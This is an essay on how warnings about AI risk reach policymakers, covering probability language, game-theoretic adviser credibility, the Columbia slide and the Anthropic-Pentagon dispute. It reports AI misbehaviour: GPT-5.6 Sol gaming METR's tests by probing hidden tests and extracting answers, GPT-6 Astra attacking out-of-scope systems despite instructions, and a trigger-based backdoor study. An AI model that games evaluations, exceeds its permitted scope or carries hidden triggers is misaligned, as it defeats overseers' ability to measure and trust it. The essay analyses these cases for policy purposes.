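Readers tend to confuse likelihood with confidence, so the American directive tells analysts not to put both in one sentence. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) reports two experiments on the problem, with 481 and 624 people, 41 of whom were intelligence analysts. Low confidence should lead readers to widen the range around an estimate, but both analysts and lay participants mostly shifted the estimate itself. An engineer who writes that she has low confidence in a finding about a possible harm may therefore lead the minister to think the harm is improbable, even though she did not claim that.

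### Numbers and false precision

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes survey experiments in which national security professionals considered high-stakes decisions after reading expert judgements. Participants who read the probabilities in numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read them in words. This is the opposite of what many officials fear, which is that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement and so encourages rash decisions.

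One possible reason is that a word like "likely" lets readers assume whatever odds suit them, while "65 percent" also shows a 35 percent chance of being wrong. These were survey answers, and officials deciding on a real operation might respond differently. It is also unclear which option counts as risky in an AI case. A minister who reads "30 percent" may hesitate either to release a model or to stop the release and ask for more tests.

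The critics were partly right about people who produce the numbers. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, those who had to give figures were more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the worst estimators. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows what this costs. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, someone who says 70 percent can expect a score of

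0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, someone who says 95 percent can expect a squared error of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. An overconfident forecast can therefore have a larger error than a forecast of 50 percent, which admits ignorance and has an error of 0.25.

Overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found it widespread among 1,894 national security officials, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Most security bureaucracies don't collect the data they would need to find such errors in their own staff.

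Good forecasters also lose information when they have to express probabilities in words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. When they rounded the forecasts to the coarser categories that words of probability allow, the forecasts became less accurate, so at least some of the lost detail was real information. If an official thinks a precaution is justified only above a certain probability, "likely" may cover values on both sides of that threshold.

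That result is harder to apply to AI warnings. Tournament forecasters answered questions that were settled within months, so anyone could check their accuracy, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An expert who gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe has no comparable track record. A minister can learn from the figure what the expert believes, but she shouldn't treat it like a weather forecast.

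Several numbers can also be hard to use together. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, advisers gave President Obama probabilities from about 40 to 95 percent that bin Laden was inside. Obama treated the odds as fifty-fifty, and later complained to the journalist Mark Bowden that such figures disguised the uncertainty. He had a point, because the advisers had mostly seen the same evidence and differed in how much weight they gave it. But if they had all written "probable", he wouldn't have known that they disagreed.

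### Two AI test results in one line

An AI evaluation usually produces a number and several pages explaining what it means. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon therefore depended on how the runs in which it cheated were counted.

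| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A one-line brief could say that "METR puts GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours". A minister might take this to mean that the model can work unattended for that long, a misreading that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against. She would probably also think that METR stood behind the figure and that Sol was no great advance. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

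Another office could just as easily report "over 270 hours", nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and cause alarm. Someone looking for a compromise might choose 71 hours, but that is the least certain of the three figures, since its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

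A more accurate line would be "METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated so often, but doubts that it is far ahead of its rivals". It is nearly as short, and it mentions the cheating, which may matter more to a minister than the time horizon. It still leaves out where the evidence came from. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR wrote that the company's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

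The second example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such attacks on targets outside the permitted scope of a test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

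*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes tests run before the model's public release. The testers gave Astra a cyber evaluation to complete, switched off the classifiers (filters meant to block such attacks), and had other language models simulate everything it acted on. A reader told only that "GPT-6 Astra carries out supply-chain attacks 29 percent of the time" would naturally think that the product on sale attacks real victims in nearly one use in three. The headline in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, mentions the simulations but not that the filters were off.

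The phrase "despite being told not to" can also mislead if it appears next to the 29.2 percent figure. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally.

An official could also underrate the result by calling it an artefact of a simulation with the safety features off. The testers switched off the filters on purpose, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. The main limitation they named was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but they thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside one. AI agents had already broken into real systems during tests that summer.

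OpenAI reported that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A minister could hear that finding from one adviser and UK AISI's from another. Both can be true, because a model can break rules less often in general but more often in one kind of hacking test. To see that, she would need to know what each group tested.

A fairer one-sentence summary of the AISI result would be "In a pre-release UK government simulation with cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier model." That is about thirty words, and it still leaves out the doubt about whether the model detected that it was in a simulation. Somebody would have to decide whether to add a second sentence.

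Dropping caveats can understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, while the median was about 15 hours. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that a setup error started the models further inside the network than intended. The testers had also switched off the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. All this makes the result less alarming, but UK AISI thought that the models' real capabilities probably exceeded what it had measured, and Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget or a human steering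 the model could improve the results. A minister whose brief omits all these caveats can't tell whether it overstates or understates the danger.

A narrow measurement can also be used to support a much broader claim. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves. ITPro traces his remarks to UK AISI's research on how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can do alone was doubling. AISI describes those tasks as a "narrow cyber suite". The doubling time doesn't measure whether AI can build AI, though faster progress at hacking is some evidence of faster progress generally, and Burnham may have had other evidence.

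### The Columbia slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to work out whether its heat shield could survive re-entry. They used a computer model called Crater and data from earlier tests, in which researchers had fired small pieces of foam at heat-shield tiles. They presented their analysis to managers on slides. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

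The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one of these slides in its 2003 report, with a critique by Edward Tufte, a specialist in how people display information. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that Crater had predicted deeper damage than the tests had found. A hurried manager could easily take it to mean that Columbia had a margin of safety.

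Further down the slide, the engineers acknowledged that foam could get through a tile's hard coating if it was heavy and fast enough, and then do significant damage. They put the most important fact at the bottom, where they wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" and, below that in the smallest type, that the foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the test.

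The real piece thus had 640 times the volume of the test piece. As cubes, the first would be about a foot across and the second less than an inch and a half. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass, so at the same speed and density the real piece would hit with 640 times the energy. Tests so far from the actual event could hardly support the title. The engineers could have reversed the order of the same facts and started with "The foam was 640 times larger than anything in our tests, so the tests cannot show that the wing is safe".

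Tufte also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide. One described a small discrepancy in a calibration test, another the 640-fold difference, and a third damage that could kill the crew. This was Kent's problem again, except that here the same writers used one word for several very different amounts.

The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. But the slide was not the only problem. The engineers' overall conclusion was reassuring, despite their doubts. Managers already regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and they did not pursue requests for pictures of the wing. The analysis on the slide concerned tiles, but the board found that the foam had broken a carbon panel on the wing's front edge. When investigators later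 fired foam at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across. With a better slide, the managers would have learned how little anyone knew and might have asked for the pictures, but they still would not have known from the slide where the hole was.

### Summaries written by language models

Officials increasingly use software for this kind of shortening. In a three-month trial in late 2024, the British government gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts and summarises documents.

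In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, which came from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on who or what a finding covered, so that a result about the patients in one trial became a result about patients in general; putting a past-tense result into the present tense; and turning a description into a recommendation.

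Most of the models often made such changes, with rates ranging from 26 to 73 percent for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely, so an official who adds that request may get a less faithful summary and trust it more.

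The one-line brief, "Astra carries out supply-chain attacks," makes two of the same changes. It drops the test conditions and puts a past result in the present tense. In medicine, the change of tense may be harmless when a treatment does work in general, and Peters and Chin-Yee's method is strict in counting it. The tense matters more for an AI model, which may have changed since the test.

Developers have also replaced the models in this study, so its percentages may not hold for the models officials use in 2026. The comparison with human experts may overstate how well officials summarize, since an overworked policy officer would probably do worse than a physician writing for other physicians. But six officials who use the same AI assistant may be more likely to drop the same caveats than six who each shorten a paper by hand. Anyone checking a summary would then have to go back to the test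 report, because a second summary might leave out the same ones.

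## When do officials believe the person who warns them?

A minister who can't check a warning herself has to decide how far to trust the person who gives it. If she knows he wants stricter rules than she does, she will discount what he tells her, and if he expects this, he may exaggerate. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information someone in his position can still convey.

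### An adviser with different preferences

Let θ be how dangerous an AI model is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for disastrous, with every value equally likely. An adviser knows θ. He sends the minister a message that she can't check, and she then chooses how strict a measure to take, y, on the same scale. She wants y to equal θ, and her loss is (y − θ)². He wants y to equal θ + b, where b is his bias, so his loss is (y − θ − b)². His message affects his loss only through her choice of y. Both know b.

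An adviser with a bias of 0.1 can't credibly report exact numbers. If the official believed his reports, he would report a danger of 0.4 as 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, he would add 0.2 instead.

He can still tell her truthfully whether the danger is above or below some cut-off, a. If he says "below", her best response is the middle of that range, a/2. If he says "above", it is (1 + a)/2. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly a must like both responses equally, so the measure he wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

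a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With a bias of b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the minister chooses a measure of either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees a danger of 0.25 wants a measure of 0.35. Since 0.15 is closer to this than 0.65, he truthfully says "below 0.3". At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero, and nothing he says is credible. The table shows the most an adviser can convey at each bias and how much this reduces the minister's expected loss compared with no advice.

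| Bias | Credible messages | Cut-offs | Reduction in the minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Two | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | 0% |

A minister who ignored every biased adviser would therefore lose useful information. The bias also hurts the adviser. With a bias of 0.1, his expected loss is about four times what it would be if the minister could trust him to report exactly what he knows.

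She also learns more from his reassurances than from his alarms. Without advice she would choose 0.5. At a bias of 0.2, "above 0.1" raises her choice only to 0.55, while "below 0.1" lowers it to 0.05. A known campaigner for AI regulation is in roughly this position. The minister learns little when he calls a model dangerous, because he would say so of nearly every model, but she should take notice if he calls one safe. A company selling a model would normally have the opposite bias, so its warnings about its own product should count for more than its assurances, unless it has something to gain from alarm.

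The bias measures only how far apart the two people's preferences are. The campaigner may sincerely care more about the harm than the minister does, and may be right to. People also seem to be more honest than the model predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) found that senders revealed more than predicted and receivers relied more on what they were told.

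### Ways to become credible

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on claims being impossible to check and lying carrying no penalty. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed what happens when someone can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A seller with excellent test results will show them, so buyers think less of sellers who show nothing. Sellers with good results then have a reason to show theirs, and the same reasoning applies in turn to sellers with weaker results. A minister could reason in the same way about a developer that won't release its test logs, but only if she knows that the logs exist and that the company has no innocent reason for secrecy.

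A warner can also show that he is sincere by making a sacrifice he wouldn't make otherwise. A developer that delays a profitable release over a danger it has found gives up revenue, when it could have just issued a press release if it only wanted attention. The delay is good evidence that the company believes its own warning, though the warning could still be wrong.

A record of accuracy helps officials judge an adviser when events later show whether the advice was right, as they do for weather forecasters. But Sobel showed in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) that an adviser with hostile aims has good reason to tell the truth about small matters so that people believe him when he lies about a large one. Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that concern for reputation can also lead an unbiased adviser to hold back a true report if it would make her look biased. The engineer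 in the water pump case might understate what she saw so that the minister doesn't think her an alarmist when she reports her next finding.

*A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) presents a model in which consulting two experts in turn is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, and never better if they are biased in the same direction. A minister who has heard from a campaigner would therefore learn more from the industry association than from another campaigner.

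### Should analysts sit close to policymakers?

Intelligence agencies have struggled with these problems for decades. In the early 1990s the CIA and Georgetown University organised about 20 interviews and three seminars with more than 60 intelligence and policy officials. In *Bridging the Intelligence-Policy Divide*, Barry, Davis and colleagues describe a cultural barrier that the analyst Mark Lowenthal had called "tribal tongues". Intelligence officers tended to treat issues in an abstract, scholarly way, while policy officials wanted to get something done. The officers complained that policymakers ignored reality abroad, and policymakers replied that the officers ignored reality in Washington and never had to answer for their mistakes.

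Policymakers were often uninterested in or hostile to predictions. They wanted facts, and what they called "opportunity analysis", which shows where a government has leverage. One official leading a negotiating team asked how the other country would probably behave, learned that it planned to exploit divisions within his own delegation, and reorganised the team. Officials will presumably listen more readily to bad news from an analyst who has already helped them in this way.

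Many of the successful relationships were informal. When a newly appointed deputy secretary learned that the people in the back row at his briefings were the experts, he cancelled the briefings and held weekly chats with them instead. Another official insisted on seeing analysts' rough drafts before reviewers had polished them. Both men got around the filtering that strips doubts from papers and gained a chance to judge the people who wrote them.

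Barry and colleagues favour closeness but warn about its risks. George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, became so concerned about CIA director William Casey's policy advocacy that he began to mistrust intelligence analysis in general. Casey's known bias thus made thousands of analysts less credible to Shultz. The interviews can't show how common this loss of trust is, because they focused on people who had made the relationship work.

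*Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology from the Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes a 1949 debate between Sherman Kent and the political scientist Willmoore Kendall over how closely intelligence analysts should work with policymakers. Kent feared that analysts who worked too closely with policymakers would lose their objectivity, though he also thought they needed guidance about what mattered. Kendall thought that analysts who kept their distance would produce work that was useless to decision-makers. Later writers called the two camps traditionalists and activists.

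Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, put more weight on domestic politics than on where analysts work within government. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011) he distinguished neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence they dislike, from politicisation, in which they press analysts to change it. Neglect is easier, but he argued that leaders turn to politicisation after they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and need the agencies' apparent agreement to win over critics at home.

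Rovner draws an example of each from the Vietnam War. In 1964 the Johnson administration neglected a CIA paper expressing doubt that a communist victory in South Vietnam would cause neighbouring countries to fall one after another. By 1967 President Johnson had publicly claimed progress. CIA analysts thought the enemy might have around half a million people under arms or in militias, but the military command insisted on a total below 300,000, and the CIA's director agreed to leave the militias out of the count. If Rovner is right, moving analysts to another building would not have protected them, and experts have the best chance of an honest hearing before the decision-maker has staked a reputation on the answer.

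### Bohr and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in 1943 and joined the Allied work on the atomic bomb. He became convinced that the bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union unless Britain and the United States opened talks on international control and told Moscow about the bomb before using it. On 16 May 1944 he made this case to Winston Churchill in Downing Street.

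The meeting lasted about half an hour. Bohr spoke softly and was hard to follow. Churchill spent much of the time arguing with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and never let Bohr explain his case properly. When Bohr asked if he could write to him instead, Churchill said he would be honoured to get a letter but hoped it would not be about politics. Bohr said afterwards that he and Churchill had not even spoken the same language.

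Bohr might not have persuaded Churchill even if he had delivered his warning better, because he was asking for something Churchill had already ruled out. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British bomb project, had earlier suggested telling the Russians about it, and Churchill, who wanted Britain and America to keep the secret, had refused. Bohr's reputation was also in physics, while his warning was a prediction about Soviet behaviour, which nobody could check.

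Churchill's distrust then affected how he interpreted everything else about Bohr. That spring the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow. Bohr showed the invitation to the British security services and cleared his reply with them. In September Churchill nevertheless held the correspondence against him, and wrote that Bohr should perhaps be locked up. He and Roosevelt signed a note rejecting Bohr's proposal and ordering inquiries into his activities, although Roosevelt had received Bohr warmly a few weeks before.

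An arms race followed, but Bohr's plan might not have prevented it. Soviet spies had already told Stalin's government about the project, and Stalin might have built a bomb whatever the Allies said.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal to lift two limits on its Claude AI models as a threat to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period.

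In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and the company said that removing the limits would contradict its values. An engineer can test Claude's reliability, but the arguments about law and values are political judgements, on which a defence secretary has no particular reason to defer to a software company.

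On 24 February Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (his department now calls itself the Department of War). Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He seems to have accepted that the warning was reasonable but denied that Anthropic had any right to enforce it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label governments normally keep for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

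Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws.

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that because nobody can fully inspect how an AI model works and Anthropic trains every new version, the military would depend on a supplier that might alter the model to suit its own views. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to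 its limits only if the department telephoned for permission in real time, a condition to which a commander could reasonably object. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the designation, also stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. New versions went through the government's own tests. The company called the episode with the contractor a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that use of Claude. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

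The refusal was a costly signal of the kind described above, since it put at risk the $200 million agreement and, by Anthropic's estimate, billions of dollars in revenue. That makes it strong evidence that the company meant what it said about autonomous weapons. But such a costly refusal could only confirm the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic's preferences differed from its own.

Hegseth also had an adviser with a stake in the matter. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

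### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed models, and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", which the government said it had lost because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin doubted that the government really feared sabotage, partly because of Michael's email and partly because other agencies were meanwhile adopting Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

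On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges were applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes as broader than the statute Lin had interpreted, and they did not say that she had misread hers.

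| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using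 the ordinary commercial model, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

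Both sides agreed that Claude was unpredictable. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government) reports that at the hearing in May, one judge who later joined the majority called it "a fundamental black box", and another worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Anthropic had given similar reasons for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank later cited the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI to support the Pentagon. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less about those dangers.

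On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). By late November the court had not announced a decision, so the FASCSA designation remained in force.

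On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael still called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk in remarks to CNBC quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record. A listener who knew only his version would find the designation easier to understand.

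### Do developers gain from warning?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies warn about their products for profit. They argue that a frightening warning is good advertising, since a model that could disrupt a country's power supply must be impressive, or that the companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who favours openly released models, made a similar accusation the next month.

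A large developer could plausibly gain from warning officials about AI, because the rules that follow may burden smaller rivals more. If complying with a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company that earns $100 million spends 5 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one that earns $50 billion spends 0.01 percent. The economist Bruce Yandle wrote in 1983 of "bootleggers and Baptists", who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a minister can't tell the direction of a developer's bias. The developer may want her to think its model is safe so that she buys it, or dangerous so that she regulates its rivals.

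Amodei answered Sacks's charge by noting that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California transparency law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A company trying to burden start-ups would be unlikely to support that law. Developers can also point to scientists with no product to sell who share many of their concerns, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The Pentagon dispute also shows that a developer can lose a great deal by insisting on a safety limit.

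None of this rules out self-interest. The exemption doesn't help a rival that earns $600 million, and a reputation for caution may win customers elsewhere. But the motive matters less if someone else can test the claim. A bootlegger who said a bar was selling alcohol on Sunday could be right, and an inspector could have checked by going there.

### Government testers as a check

The UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can do some of this inspection. Neither sells a model, and both have tested developers' models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A minister who heard about such a flaw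 from CAISI would have much less reason to suspect a sales pitch.

Testers depend on the companies for access, however. A developer can decide which model to hand over, when, and with how much information about its training. If the developer withdraws, the minister may not know whether it is hiding something or only objects to the terms. The institutes can ask for deeper access, as UK AISI evidently had when it tested GPT-6 Astra with the cyber filters off, but the agreements are voluntary and a company can decline to renew them.

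The government institutes that test AI models have small budgets compared with the companies whose models they test. UK AISI gave its funding in 2025 as £66 million a year, and Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Training a single leading model can cost several times as much as both together. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the small budgets matter less for checking a particular claim, but they limit how many claims the institutes can check before the next model arrives.

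Some claims are hard to test no matter how much money is available. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester who didn't know which words triggered it could easily have passed the model as safe. Michael's worry that a supplier might hide something in a new version is therefore reasonable on technical grounds, although it applies to every supplier and he had no evidence that Anthropic had done it.

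A government laboratory could have tested Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons more directly by running Claude through simulated engagements and counting how often it chose the wrong target. Hegseth and Amodei would still have had to settle how many errors were too many and who had the right to decide.

Government testers also answer to superiors with other interests. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and in February 2025 the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. An official who doubts a tester's independence can ask another country's institute to repeat the work, if the developer gives that institute access to the model.

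## Why do leaders who have been warned often not act?

A minister can understand a warning, trust the person who gave it and still do nothing. Sometimes this is a mistake, but sometimes it is the best decision she could have made with what she knew, and people call it a mistake only because the harm then happened. The action rule introduced earlier helps to tell these cases apart. Under that rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the precaution's cost, or pL > C.

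### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose holding back the model that shut off the simulated pumps would cost £20 million, and an attack on a real utility would cost £200 million. Holding it back is worth the cost if the probability of such an attack is above 20/200, or 10 percent.

Suppose two ministers read that an attack is "very unlikely", which covers 5 to 20 percent on the American scale of estimative language. One takes it to mean 8 percent, calculates an expected loss of £16 million from allowing the release, and lets it go ahead. The other takes it to mean 12 percent, calculates an expected loss of £24 million, and stops the release.

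A misreading this close to the threshold costs only a few million pounds on average, but a bigger one costs much more. If the true probability is 30 percent and the minister infers 8 percent, she accepts an expected loss of £60 million to save £20 million.

A precaution that only partly works is justified only if the harm is more probable. If the hold prevents a share e of the expected loss, the threshold becomes C/(eL). Attackers who can't get this model might use a rival company's, so the hold might prevent only half the loss, which would raise the threshold to 20 percent.

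A leader can also wait. Suppose the minister puts the probability at 30 percent, and a month of tests would settle whether the danger is real. If she waits, she pays for the hold only if it is, but the attack may come first. Let h be the chance that a real attack would come within the month. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of pounds, is

0.3 × [200h + 20(1 − h)] = 6 + 54h

This is less than the £20 million cost of acting now if h is below about 26 percent. Tests seldom settle a question completely, so the real limit is lower. Still, a minister who asks for another month isn't necessarily evading the decision. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell model a similar choice one step earlier, when an analyst who has seen some signs of an attack must either alert the principal or wait for more evidence.

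### Blame and other aims

Leaders also consider what will happen to them. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer argues that a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong visibly suffers for a decision everyone can trace to her, but shares the blame with predecessors, colleagues and the institution if she ignores a warning that proves right.

If the minister dreads the blame for a false alarm as much as a £30 million loss, and the blame for a missed warning as much as a £20 million loss, then acting costs her 20 + 30(1 − p) and not acting costs her 220p, in millions of pounds. She acts only when p is above 20 percent, twice the original threshold. After a disaster, she might dread the blame for another miss as much as a £300 million loss, and the blame for a false alarm only as much as a £5 million loss. Her threshold would then fall to about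 5 percent, so blame can also make her overreact, by taking precautions that aren't worth their cost.

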